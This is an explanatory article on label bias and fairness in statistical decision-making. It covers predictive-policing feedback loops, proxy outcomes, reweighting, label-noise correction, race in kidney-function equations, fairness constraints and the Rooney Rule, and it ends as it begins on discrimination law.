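An arrest depends not only on what someone did but also on where the police patrol and whom they stop. If risk scores rely on arrests, a court that treats people with equal scores equally can therefore pass on discrimination by the police. The evidence of unequal arrests is strongest for offences such as drug use, but *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest varies with the offender's race for violent crimes too.

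Predictive policing can perpetuate bias in crime records. The police use past records to predict where crime will occur, patrol those areas, and add what they find to the records used for the next prediction. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a simple version with one officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen with probability equal to its share of all recorded crimes. If the officer finds a crime there, the area's count rises by one.

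Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, but past policing has left 60 recorded crimes in the first and 40 in the second. The first area's share of patrols will settle near 60%, most likely between 50% and 70%. The officer records crime accurately in both places but never learns that the areas are equally safe, because more visits to the first area keep producing more records there.

If the crime rates differ, the higher one eventually takes over. Let x be the first area's share of the records, and λ₁ and λ₂ the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each area. The chance that the next recorded crime comes from the first area is

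xλ₁ / (xλ₁ + (1 − x)λ₂).

With λ₁ = 10%, λ₂ = 11% and equal records at the start, the formula gives 47.6%. That would be the right share if patrols should be proportional to crime. But once x falls to 47.6%, the formula gives a lower number, and the same happens at every later value. Ensign and colleagues prove that the first area's share eventually falls to zero with probability 1.

The eventual outcome can take a very long time to arrive. With crime rates this close, the second area's records must grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of the first area's records to the second's halves. Crime patterns will change before any police force records that much crime. When areas have similar crime rates, the lasting influence of the early records is therefore the more practical concern.

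Most forces also use crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where officers go. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the feedback without removing it. By their formula, if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the first area's share settles at 46.4%, close to the correct 47.6%. If reports have only a tenth of the weight, it settles at 37.6%. These figures assume that residents report crime equally readily in both areas.

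Ensign and colleagues describe a simulation in which Lum and Isaac applied the commercial program PredPol to drug crime in Oakland, California. The program repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from estimates of drug use based on public health data.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) tested three systems on crime data from Baltimore. Bias between neighbourhoods grew in most scenarios, unless a shift in recorded crime drew the police elsewhere. Racial bias grew in fewer scenarios. A longer simulation might have changed that result, but the researchers decided against one because crime patterns would also have shifted, making it hard to tell how much of any change came from the feedback between policing and recorded crime.

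## What repairs a biased measurement?

The safest way to repair a biased record is to replace it with a better one. If that isn't possible, an analyst can leave out the inputs that carry the bias or correct the record by calculation. Both options require assumptions about how the bias arose, and calculation usually requires more of them.

### Finding a better proxy

Obermeyer and colleagues removed most of the bias they found in a health program by changing the outcome it predicted. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) proposes a statistic for choosing between possible outcomes, based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. Among the patients at highest risk, the statistic differed clearly between Black and white patients when the outcome was total cost, but not significantly when it was active chronic conditions.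 Similar values in two groups don't show that the outcome is measured correctly, though, because doctors might fail to diagnose many illnesses in both.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, suggest recording the true outcome for a small sample when recording it for everyone would cost too much. The 200 applicants whom the training programme retested are such a sample. The sample may be too small to train a model, but researchers can still use it to find which of several models trained on the proxy best predicts the true outcome.

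### Leaving out inputs

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when a recorded outcome is biased, giving a model an extra input can improve its predictions of the record but worsen its predictions of the truth. Developers often include every input they have, expecting unhelpful ones to have no effect. The researchers show that this practice is sound when the recorded outcome is accurate or contains only independent random errors.

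Suppose that police make an arrest for one in five offences in a heavily policed area and one in ten elsewhere. Two people each have two past arrests, so the one in the heavily policed area probably committed 10 offences and the other 20. If the average is 15 and people tend to move halfway back towards it, the first person will commit about 12.5 offences in future and the second about 17.5. Police will then arrest the first person about 2.5 times and the second about 1.75 times. A model given the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, even though that person will commit fewer offences.

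Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, X the inputs already in the model and Z the input in question, and assume that the model's prediction changes linearly with Z. Leaving Z out improves predictions of Y if, among people with the same X, Z is on average positively related to Y′ but negatively related to Y, or the reverse. Leaving Z out also helps if it affects the predictions but, among people with the same X, has on average no relation to Y.

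These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Let G be the amount by which Z reduces the mean squared error in predicting the record, and let C be the average covariance between the full model's predictions and the truth among people with the same X. Then

error with Z − error without Z = G − 2C,

where both errors concern the true outcome. Leaving Z out therefore helps whenever C is less than half of G, even if C is positive.

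The researchers also built a simple model of policing, and their 2023 preprint gives its equations. The table, where lower numbers are better, applies these equations to a case in which the neighbourhood affects arrests but not behaviour.

| Inputs | Mean squared error for future arrests | Mean squared error for future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (predict the average for everyone) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
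| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

The model predicts arrests best when it includes the neighbourhood, but it then predicts behaviour less accurately than if it assigned everyone the average. Including the neighbourhood would improve the predictions of behaviour if the neighbourhood had a strong enough effect on behaviour.

An analyst can calculate how Z relates to the record but usually has to guess how it relates to the truth. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this with 25,918 felony arrests in an American county. They had real data on rearrests but had to simulate reoffending. Leaving out whether an arrest happened in a heavily policed area improved the predictions in some simulations and worsened them in others, depending on the assumed relationship between the area and crime.

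They could check their method more directly on Obermeyer and colleagues' synthetic health dataset, because it includes both cost and illness. One model predicted future costs from 150 inputs. Another used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients, however many places the program had.

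Dropping an input doesn't repair the others. In the policing example, a model without neighbourhood as an input still uses past arrests, which overstate how much people in heavily policed areas offend.

### An admissions experiment

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) developed a practical way to choose inputs and tested it against a bias of known size. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored on a scale from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, although the scores may be biased themselves. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by the same average amount, which they varied from 0 to 2.5 points, giving men an average artificial advantage of 0 to 5 points.

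They trained models to predict the biased scores, mainly from applicants' essays, résumés, transcripts and letters of recommendation. They first turned each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content. They gave the models no explicit information about gender, but the embeddings still contained information about it. Given the embeddings of a randomly chosen man and woman, a model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time.

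The researchers then imagined admitting the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. The proportion of women admitted fell sharply as b grew, and was effectively zero at b = 2.5. The average original score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

To measure the models' bias, they made a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns and other signs of gender. The predicted score for the male version minus that for the female version closely followed the formula

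gap = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912.

The 0.912 measures how strongly the swap changes the apparent probability that the applicant is a man. If the embeddings contained no information about gender, this number would be zero, and the model would not inherit the added bias. When b is 2.5, the model rates the male version about 3.9 points higher.

The −0.67 means that a model trained on the original scores, with no bias added, rated the female version higher. Isley and colleagues think the model lacked relevant information. If women had more public service experience, for example, and the embeddings didn't capture it, the model could use signs that an applicant was a woman in its place. When the researchers added more detailed information about applicants, the bias almost disappeared, which suggests that the officers' scores hadn't caused it.

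A model can therefore fail a name-swap test even if its labels are unbiased. Isley and colleagues suggest that this may have happened at Amazon, where an experimental hiring program penalised résumés containing the word "women's". Missing information could have caused this penalty, which people usually blame on biased hiring records. A model trained on biased labels can also pass the test. By the formula above, this would happen with b at about 0.37, because the label bias and the bias from missing information would cancel out.

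For their own remedy, the researchers worked with admissions staff to draw up a rubric of 396 items the staff wanted to know about, including grades in particular subjects, work experience and the strength of recommendations. OpenAI's GPT-5 models filled in the items for each applicant, and a simple model predicted scores from those items alone. Swapping the signs of gender made almost no difference to the predictions at any level of b. Of all the methods the researchers compared, this method admitted the classes with the best gender balance and the highest original scores.

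One other method removed names, pronouns and similar signs before computing the embeddings, but a model could still distinguish men's applications from women's 81.2% of the time. Another averaged the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This guarantees that a model passes the name-swap test, but here it also removed the points that had compensated for women's missing qualifications, so the model admitted too few women.

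Models that used the embeddings predicted the biased scores better, while the rubric model predicted the original scores better. One would expect this from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result if the embeddings add little relevant information beyond the rubric.

The experiment favoured the rubric because staff from the programme whose scores were treated as the truth also helped to write it. The added bias also depended only on gender. Real assessors might undervalue something that women do more often, such as public service, and a model trained on their scores would then give it too little weight. A rubric also cannot repair a biased grade or letter of recommendation. Writing a rubric takes a lot of time and expertise, though it can lead staff to discuss what they are looking for.

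### Correcting the labels

Another approach keeps the inputs and corrects for errors in the recorded outcome. Reweighting does this without changing any label, by making some people count for more during training. In a common version by Kamiran and Calders, a person in group g with recorded outcome y gets the weight

P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y).

This weighting makes the recorded outcome unrelated to group in the weighted data. In the training programme's entrance test, 1,000 people in group A and 800 in group B passed. Passes are weighted by 0.9 in A and 1.125 in B, and failures by 1.1 in A and about 0.92 in B. Each group then has the equivalent of 900 passes and 1,100 failures.

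Reweighting helps in case 1, where the groups are equally qualified and the test is faulty. Case 3 has the same test results and therefore the same weights, but there the weights remove a real difference between the groups.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, proved that training on biased labels, with each example weighted correctly, is equivalent to training on the true labels with a slightly different mix of people. They assume that the true labels satisfy the developer's chosen fairness criterion. If that criterion is demographic parity, this assumption is a form of WAE. They also assume that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows.

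*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) assumes that some of one group's positive examples are mislabelled as negative at random. Under further conditions, either reweighting or requiring equal true positive rates recovers the best possible classifier, but requiring equalised odds or demographic parity does not.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated reweighting when the labels are accurate and the groups really differ. In one set of simulations, 13.5% of a minority had a medical condition, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighting raised the share of the minority's cases that a model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or by about 82 cases per 10,000 members of the minority. The gap in miss rates between the groups shrank, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from missing more cases in the minority.

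Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only that would not have noticed the harm. Most of the harm fell on the minority because reweighting pulls each group's predicted risk towards the overall rate, which is closer to the majority's rate.

Ionescu and colleagues point out that reweighting might also help if the records missed many of the minority's cases. Their example is postpartum depression. American doctors screen and treat women from ethnic minorities for it less often than other women. If the true rate is higher among these women and the records are accurate, reweighting would hide cases, but if the recorded rate is low because doctors overlook cases, reweighting might partly correct the bias.

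### Using each group's error rates

If an analyst knows how often the record is wrong in each group, they can correct it without assuming that the groups are equal. Let e₁ be the share of qualified people whom the record lists as unqualified, and e₀ the share of unqualified people whom it lists as qualified. Rearranging the earlier formula for the pass rate then gives the true share of qualified people:

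q = (recorded share − e₀) / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

For group B, this gives 50% with case 1's error rates (30% and 10%) and 37.5% with case 3's (10% and 10%). Using case 1's rates in case 3 would therefore overestimate the number of qualified people by 250.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, apply the same idea to training. A model learns by reducing a penalty, or loss, for wrong predictions. If L₁ is the penalty when the true label is positive and L₀ the penalty when it is negative, they replace the penalty for someone with a positive recorded label by

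((1 − e₀) × L₁ − e₁ × L₀) / (1 − e₁ − e₀),

and use the mirror image for a negative label. Some individual penalties become negative, but on average they equal those the model would have received with the true labels.

For example, suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. If the model correctly predicts that a qualified member of B in case 1 is qualified, the corrected penalty is −0.5 when the record is correct, which happens 70% of the time, and about 1.17 when it is wrong. The average is zero, the same as the original penalty for a correct prediction.

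Wang and colleagues tested label correction by adding errors to the labels in several standard datasets. In census data, a model trained on the faulty labels with a fairness constraint still had error rates that differed by 8.4 percentage points between men and women. Correcting the labels using the true rates of label error reduced the difference to 1.5 points and raised accuracy from 76% to 81%. With estimated rates, the difference was about as small, but accuracy didn't improve. In a dataset of only 1,000 borrowers, the correction increased the difference from 2.7 points to at least about 11.

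Wang and colleagues also ran the method on the census data without adding errors. The method still estimated error rates and corrected for them, which lowered accuracy from 84% to 77% and increased the difference between the groups from 0.5 to 3.5 points. The original labels may not have been perfect, but they warn that correcting accurate labels could increase inequality.

The estimates came from a preliminary model that was trained on the faulty labels and flagged labels that conflicted with its confident predictions. This method can find random mistakes but is less likely to find a consistent bias, because the preliminary model may learn that bias. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) points out that random mistakes matter too, because they make a model need more data and look less accurate than it is.

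Adriaensen and colleagues explain that a model can't learn the error rates along with everything else, because different combinations of error rates and predictions can fit the same labels equally well. They recommend estimating the rates from a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels. The estimates needn't be exact, since in their simulations with a true bias rate of 30%, assuming a slightly different rate did little harm. Larger mistakes reduced accuracy and left the wrong gap between groups.

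They also tried their method on a real human bias. Other researchers had primed people to underrate male students, then asked them to predict whether students would pass an exam. The exam results served as the unbiased labels. Adriaensen and colleagues' method predicted these results better than the established methods they tried, although those methods seemed better when judged against the biased predictions. Their method again had an advantage because it used the known size of the bias.

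If no sample has trustworthy labels, an analyst can repeat the correction with a range of plausible error rates, much as Fogliato and colleagues did when they checked findings about COMPAS. If the results vary widely, the correction depends mainly on the analyst's assumptions.

### Adjusting scores by group

An analyst can also adjust scores directly, as the college did when it added 10 points to every score in group B. But American law forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex. Correcting for a difference in reliability is more complicated, because it raises some scores and lowers others.

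With normally distributed ability and errors, the estimate used earlier for groups H and L is, in general form,

E[θ | x, g] = r × x + (1 − r) × (group mean),

where θ is a person's ability, x their score and r the test's reliability in their group g. Suppose that two groups both have an average ability of 100, but the test has a reliability of 0.9 in one and 0.6 in the other.

| Score | Estimated ability, reliability 0.9 | Estimated ability, reliability 0.6 |
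|---|---|---|
| 120 | 118 | 112 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 82 | 88 |

An employer who wants the most able applicants would therefore prefer the person from the first group when both score 120, even if the employer disliked neither group. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Edmund Phelps set out the theory in 1972, and Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain developed it in 1977. Aigner and Cain noted that the correction helps low scorers in the less reliably tested group as much as it hurts that group's high scorers, so if employers pay people in proportion to their estimated ability, the groups earn the same on average.

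The effects don't cancel out when an employer selects only from the top. Suppose that ability has a standard deviation of 15 in both groups, and the employer hires everyone whose estimated ability is at least 115. Applicants from the first group need a score of about 117, and those from the second need 125. The employer hires 14.6% of the first group and 9.8% of the second, although 15.9% of each group have an actual ability above 115.

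If the employer used the same cut-off of 117 for everyone, it would hire about 19% of the second group, because a noisier test produces more extreme scores. More of those hired would have scored high by luck. The adjustment makes the best use of a poor test, but talented people in the second group still lose out because of the test's faults. A more reliable test would help them more. By a standard formula in test theory, raising the reliability from 0.6 to 0.9 takes six times as many questions of the same quality.

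### Race in kidney tests

Doctors usually assess kidney function by measuring creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. An equation converts the result into an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. In the studies behind a widely used equation from 2009, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same kidney function. The equation therefore multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159.

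The adjustment could delay treatment. In the United States, adults can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the adjustment was given 20.9 and could not yet start. Critics also objected that race is a social category, that nobody had established why creatinine levels differed, and that a single multiplier treated all Black patients as alike.

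In 2021 two American kidney organisations recommended an equation that estimates kidney function without using race. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, published that year by Lesley Inker and colleagues, compared several equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The table gives the median errors, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

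| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Removing race from the equation thus widened the difference in error between the groups from 3.2 to 7.5. It also changed who was likely to benefit. A low estimate can get a patient to a specialist or onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce a drug dose or reject someone as a kidney donor.

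From January 2023, American transplant centres had to recalculate the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation had delayed. By the spring of 2024, more than 14,000 patients had gained an average of about two years of waiting time.

Inker and colleagues also tested equations that add cystatin C, a substance in the blood that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Without race, these equations were more accurate than the new equation based on creatinine alone, and their errors differed less between Black patients and others.

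## What repairs a discriminatory rule, and what happens when the wrong remedy is used?

If a decision rule treats people with equal records differently, an organisation can change the rule without changing the records. It can hide group membership from whoever decides, give its staff a fixed procedure, or apply one cut-off to everyone. It can also require the decisions to satisfy a fairness statistic, such as equal admission rates. If the records themselves are biased, these remedies may do nothing or make matters worse.

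### Hiding group membership

A program that isn't given applicants' sex can't subtract points because an applicant is a woman. Removing that input ends the plainest kind of direct discrimination, but other inputs may reveal the same information, as they did in Isley and colleagues' admissions experiment.

A developer can delete such stand-ins too, but many of them also carry relevant information. A lender that dropped every input related to ethnicity might lose income and repayment history. The lender can check whether an input still helps predict repayment among people of the same ethnicity. If it doesn't, it was useful only as a sign of ethnicity, and the lender would lose little relevant information by dropping it. This check works only if the repayment records are accurate.

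Hiding group membership can also create a disparity. Joachim Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, includes simulations of a college whose test scores understate one group's ability but whose records of who was suitable are correct. A model given each applicant's group could learn that the same score meant greater ability in the underrated group, and its decisions showed no gap. Without that information, the model was less accurate, and gaps appeared on every fairness measure the researchers used.

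Employers can hide group membership from recruiters by removing names from applications before anyone reads them. Recruiters then can't prefer familiar surnames, so this should reduce the kind of discrimination that correspondence experiments detect. It doesn't prevent discrimination by an interviewer who meets the applicant later. It also stops a committee from making a justified allowance, such as one for women whose manager is known to underrate them.

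Staff can also structure the decision by agreeing on the criteria and their weights before they open any files, and by asking every candidate the same questions. This makes it harder to excuse a weakness in one applicant and hold it against another. But people can apply a bad criterion consistently, as the Duke Power Company did with its diploma requirement.

### Equal cut-offs and equal statistics

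A single cut-off removes a double standard, and it works well if a given score means the same thing in every group. Otherwise, it passes the test's bias on to the decisions.

A fairness constraint instead applies to the rule's results. If the constraint requires either demographic parity or accepting the same share of qualified people in each group, the decision-maker's best rule generally has a separate cut-off for each group. Equalised odds may also require making some decisions by lottery.

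Requiring a lender's borrowers to repay at the same rate in both groups can have a perverse result. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a proof that the lender's most profitable option under this constraint can be to accept the worst applicants from one group and refuse the best. Suppose that 80% of a bank's borrowers in group A repay. In group B, 100 applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and 300 have an 80% chance. If the bank lent to all 400, about 84% of B's borrowers would repay, which breaks the constraint. The bank can satisfy it by refusing the 100 safest applicants and lending to the other 300. This can cost the bank less than changing its decisions in group A if group A is much larger.

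Constraints and similar methods often fail to improve fairness even by the measures they target. *FairSelect* (2026) reports that, in tests on artificial and clinical data, only a minority of runs using a single method improved the fairness measures. Many runs made no difference or widened the gaps between subgroups.

### Filling group B's missing 200 places

In all three cases, the training programme admits 1,000 people from group A and 800 from group B. Suppose a regulator orders it in each case to raise the number from B to 1,000. The effect of the order depends on who the extra 200 people are.

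In case 2, the programme refused 200 people from B who had passed the test. If it ends the unequal treatment, it admits those 200, of whom 180 are qualified. The number of qualified people admitted from B rises from 720 to 900, the same as in A.

In case 1, everyone who passed is already in, so the programme has to choose from the 1,200 members of B who failed. Of these, 300 are qualified, but the programme can't tell which ones from a pass-or-fail result. Admitting 200 at random adds about 50 qualified people and 150 unqualified ones. If the programme instead replaced the test with one that worked as well for B as for A, 1,000 people from B would pass and 900 of them would be qualified. The programme would fill the same number of places, but the number of qualified people admitted would be 150 higher.

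In case 3, only 75 of the 1,200 who failed are qualified, so 200 random admissions add about 12.

| | Qualified people admitted from B at first | After admitting 200 of those who failed, at random | After repairing the actual fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: faulty test | 700 | 750 | 900, with a better test |
| Case 2: unequal rule | 720 | 740 | 900, by admitting everyone who passes |
| Case 3: real difference | 675 | about 687 | No fault in the test or the rule |

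Every result in the last two columns, except the empty one for case 3, satisfies demographic parity. A regulator who checked only admission rates would therefore see no difference between a repair that finds 200 more qualified people and a lottery that finds 50.

The other remedies also fail when the programme applies them to the wrong case. Hiding group membership changes nothing in case 1, because the programme already ignores it. A better test for B changes little in case 2 if the programme keeps refusing one in five of B's members who pass. In case 3, even with a perfect test, the programme would admit 1,000 people from A and 750 from B, widening the gap from 10 points to 12.5.

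The programme could also reach parity by refusing 200 people from A who passed, 180 of them qualified. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that methods for reducing bias in models trained on tabular data often help the disadvantaged group but significantly harm the other. It also tested a method that adjusts decisions only for the disadvantaged group. This avoids harming the other group but can increase the total number of people selected, which is a problem for an organisation with a fixed number of loans or places.

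A graded score would let the programme do better than a lottery. Suppose that, in case 1, 100 of the 200 highest-scoring people in B who failed are qualified. Lowering B's cut-off to admit those 200 would add 100 qualified people, instead of the 50 added by a lottery. If the test's bias were the same for everyone in B, a lower cut-off could cancel it completely. The gain is smaller when the test's errors are less regular, because the people just below the cut-off may not be the ones the test underrated.

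### When a constraint recovers the right rule

Under some conditions, a constraint on the rule can fully offset bias in the records. Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl proved this for equal opportunity in *Recovering from Biased Data*. Equal opportunity is the half of equalised odds that requires a rule to accept the same share of qualified people in each group.

They assume that the data for group A are accurate, while the data for group B list some qualified people as unqualified and may omit some people, in both cases at random. They also assume that the best possible rule accepts the same share of each group and makes errors at the same rate in each, so the groups are equally qualified. They assume unlimited data as well.

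Suppose group A has 2,000 people and group B has 1,000, and the best rule accepts half of each group and classifies 80% of people correctly. It accepts 500 people from B, of whom 400 are qualified. If the record wrongly lists half of those 400 as unqualified, then 300 of the 500 acceptances look like mistakes. A model trained on this record would learn to reject all 500, and everyone else in B too.

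Equal opportunity prevents this because a model that accepts no qualified people from B must also accept none from A. The best rule accepts 1,000 people from A, and the record correctly lists 800 of them as qualified. Compared with that rule, refusing everyone would produce 100 fewer apparent errors in B but 600 more in A. The best rule therefore makes fewer errors overall, even when judged by the record.

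The best rule also satisfies the constraint on the biased record. It accepts 800 of the 1,000 people listed as qualified in A and 200 of the 250 in B, which is 80% in each case. The shares match because the people still listed as qualified in B are a random sample of all the qualified people in B.

Let r be B's share of the population, e the best rule's error rate, and v the share of B's qualified members whom the record lists as unqualified. If nobody is missing from the data, Blum and Stangl's condition simplifies to

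1 − 2e > 2rv(1 − e).

With groups of equal size and an error rate of 20%, the constraint works as long as the record mislabels fewer than 75% of B's qualified members. If B makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule has an error rate below 25%, the constraint works for any mislabelling rate below 100%. Under the same conditions, it also works when many of B's members are missing from the data.

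Equalised odds fails here because it also requires equal false positive rates. When the best rule accepts someone whom the record wrongly lists as unqualified, that person counts as a false positive. In the example, the best rule's recorded false positive rate is 20% in A and 40% in B, so equalised odds would rule it out.

Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but their counterexample depends on people being missing from the data. If half of each group is qualified and half of B's qualified members are missing, a perfect rule accepts 50% of A but only a third of the people recorded in B, which violates parity. When labels are wrong but nobody is missing, the best rule accepts equal shares of both groups, so parity permits it. The argument about refusing everyone then applies just as it does for equal opportunity.

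Reweighting can fail when two biases cancel out in the recorded share of qualified people. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, and group B has 300 qualified members and 900 unqualified ones. The data omit 600 of the unqualified members and label 150 of the qualified ones as unqualified. Of the 600 people left in the data, 150 are recorded as qualified, which is still a quarter, so reweighting corrects neither bias.

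Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended the theorem to other kinds of data, bias and constraint. The extension for equal opportunity still needs the most accurate rule to be fair on the true data, so the question of whether the groups really are equal remains. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) tried to reproduce the original result with finite datasets and found that coming close often took a prohibitive amount of data. When the researchers relaxed some of the assumptions about the groups and the bias, the result broke down completely.

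### Reserving a place for an undervalued group

In 2002, America's National Football League began requiring teams looking for a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. Companies including Amazon and Microsoft later adopted versions of this "Rooney Rule". Critics worry that the rule makes employers interview weaker candidates. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when it should instead raise the quality of the finalists.

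In their model, a committee chooses finalists from a large pool, with α minority applicants for every majority applicant. Potential has the same distribution in both groups, which is WAE again. The committee judges majority applicants correctly but divides each minority applicant's potential by β, a number greater than 1. Potential follows a power law, in which a few people are far better than the rest:

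P(potential ≥ t) = t^−(1 + δ), for t ≥ 1.

The smaller δ is, the more the best people stand out. Lifetime citations of scientists roughly follow this pattern.

The simplest case is a committee so biased that it ranks every majority applicant above every minority one. It has two finalists to choose. Left alone, it takes the two best majority applicants, and under the Rooney Rule it replaces the second with the best minority applicant. If the best majority applicant has an expected potential of z, the second-best has δ/(1 + δ) × z and the best minority applicant has about α^(1/(1 + δ)) × z. The rule therefore raises the finalists' expected total potential if

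α^(1/(1 + δ)) > δ/(1 + δ).

When δ = 1, the rule improves the finalists only if α is greater than ¼. With 100 majority and 36 minority applicants, the rule replaces someone with an expected potential of 0.5z with someone at 0.6z. With only 16 minority applicants, the replacement's expected potential is 0.4z, so the finalists get worse.

For a less biased committee, the condition also depends on β, because a minority applicant whom the committee passed over is more likely to have really been weaker. The table shows the bias that Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula requires when δ = 1 and there are two finalists.

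| Minority applicants per 100 majority applicants | The rule raises expected quality if the committee divides minority applicants' potential by more than |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1.9 |
| 50 | about 2.9 |
| 30 | about 8.9 |
| 25 or fewer | No amount of bias is enough |

In this setting, reserving one of only two places for a small group helps only when bias is severe. The rule is more likely to help when there are more finalists, and adding a finalist can't turn a helpful rule into a harmful one. It is also more likely to help when potential has an upper limit, as it might in a job where no one can do far better than everyone else. In that case, with two finalists, equal numbers of applicants from each group and a large enough pool, the rule helps against almost any consistent undervaluation.

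These results concern only the quality of the finalists. An employer might also widen its interviews because interviewing people from an undervalued group could change how the committee judges them. In *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias*, Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020) modelled a committee that learns from its own selections. Under the rule, the committee's bias fell at a rate that depended on the length of the shortlist. Without the rule, the rate depended on the total number of candidates, so a committee with a large pool learned much more slowly.

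Applicants may also face more than one bias. If a committee reserves one place for a woman and one for a Black applicant, it could choose a white woman and a Black man and leave out Black women, whom it may undervalue most. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) therefore argues for constraints that cover such intersections.

### Simulations in which the bias is known

Researchers who simulate their data know the true outcomes, so they can see which remedy suits which bias. For the simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, first published in 2023, Baumann and four colleagues created 100,000 artificial people per scenario and increased one type of bias at a time. They compared an ordinary model with versions that did not use group membership, enforced demographic parity or enforced equal opportunity.

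| Known bias | Group membership hidden | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference in applicants' skills | No effect | Equal admission rates, but lower accuracy | Constraint met, but some other gaps grew |
| Recorded loan repayment understated equally for all women | Removed the gaps | Removed the gaps | Failed |
| Repayment understated for low-paid women and overstated for high-paid women | Removed the gaps | Equal approval rates, but other gaps remained | Failed |

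Demographic parity worked in the second scenario because the bias lowered every woman's record by the same amount, so a lower cut-off for women could cancel it. In the third scenario, bank clerks were strict about deadlines with low-paid women and lenient with high-paid ones. Parity then approved the right number of women, but some of them should not have been approved.

Equal opportunity failed because the researchers enforced it on the biased record, as a real bank would have to. It succeeds in Blum and Stangl's theorem, which also uses a biased record, probably because that record mislabels qualified people at random, whereas the record in the second scenario mislabels those who only just qualify. The women still listed as creditworthy are then stronger applicants than creditworthy women in general. If a bank approves the same share of listed women and listed men, it will therefore approve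 a smaller share of the women who could repay than of the men who could.

Hiding group membership worked well in both lending scenarios, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The other inputs were accurate and contained no information about sex, so the model had no way to learn the clerks' bias. Real application documents usually reveal a good deal about an applicant's sex.

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, simulated a model that learns from unfair past decisions, in which decision-makers had refused some deserving members of one group and accepted some undeserving members of the other. The researchers measured how well each method predicted both the past decisions and the deserved ones. The table shows the probability that a model ranks a random person with a favourable decision above a random person with an unfavourable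 one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Past decisions | Deserved decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.772 | 0.603 |
| Group membership hidden | 0.628 | 0.766 |
| Constraint that group has no average effect on the prediction | 0.628 | 0.735 |
| Reweighting, by Jiang and Nachum's method | 0.676 | 0.795 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.606 | 0.820 |

The ordinary model predicted past decisions best, but every remedy predicted the deserved decisions more accurately than it did. A developer who tested these methods only against past decisions would have chosen the ordinary model and concluded that fairness reduces accuracy.

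Zhang and colleagues' own method estimates how past decision-makers distorted their decisions, and it had an advantage because the artificial data met its assumptions. The first is that people with the same relevant characteristics deserve the same treatment whatever their group, which excludes real differences that those characteristics don't capture. The second is that the unfairness runs in one direction, so the disadvantaged group receives no undeserved favours and the other group receives no undeserved refusals. The third is that the data contain something that helps to predict what people deserve but doesn't affect how unfairly decision-makers treat them. When the researchers broke the second assumption by letting 10% of decisions go the wrong way in each of those two situations, the method's score for deserved decisions fell from 0.820 to 0.803. This was still the highest score, but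 the method's estimate of how many past decisions were unfair became unreliable.

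## How does discrimination law treat the two?

An organisation that finds a bias in its tests or decisions can't always use the statistically best remedy, because the law restricts how it may use group membership. The law also has its own two categories of discrimination. In the United States, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, and disparate impact means using a neutral practice that excludes more of one group without a good enough reason. British and EU lawyers call roughly the same things direct and indirect discrimination.

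These legal categories classify cases by why someone lost out, whereas direct discrimination and structural bias are distinguished by the stage at which unequal treatment arises. The legal and technical categories therefore divide cases differently, although they look similar.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law on discrimination at work, forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic, and the EU's equality directives define it similarly.

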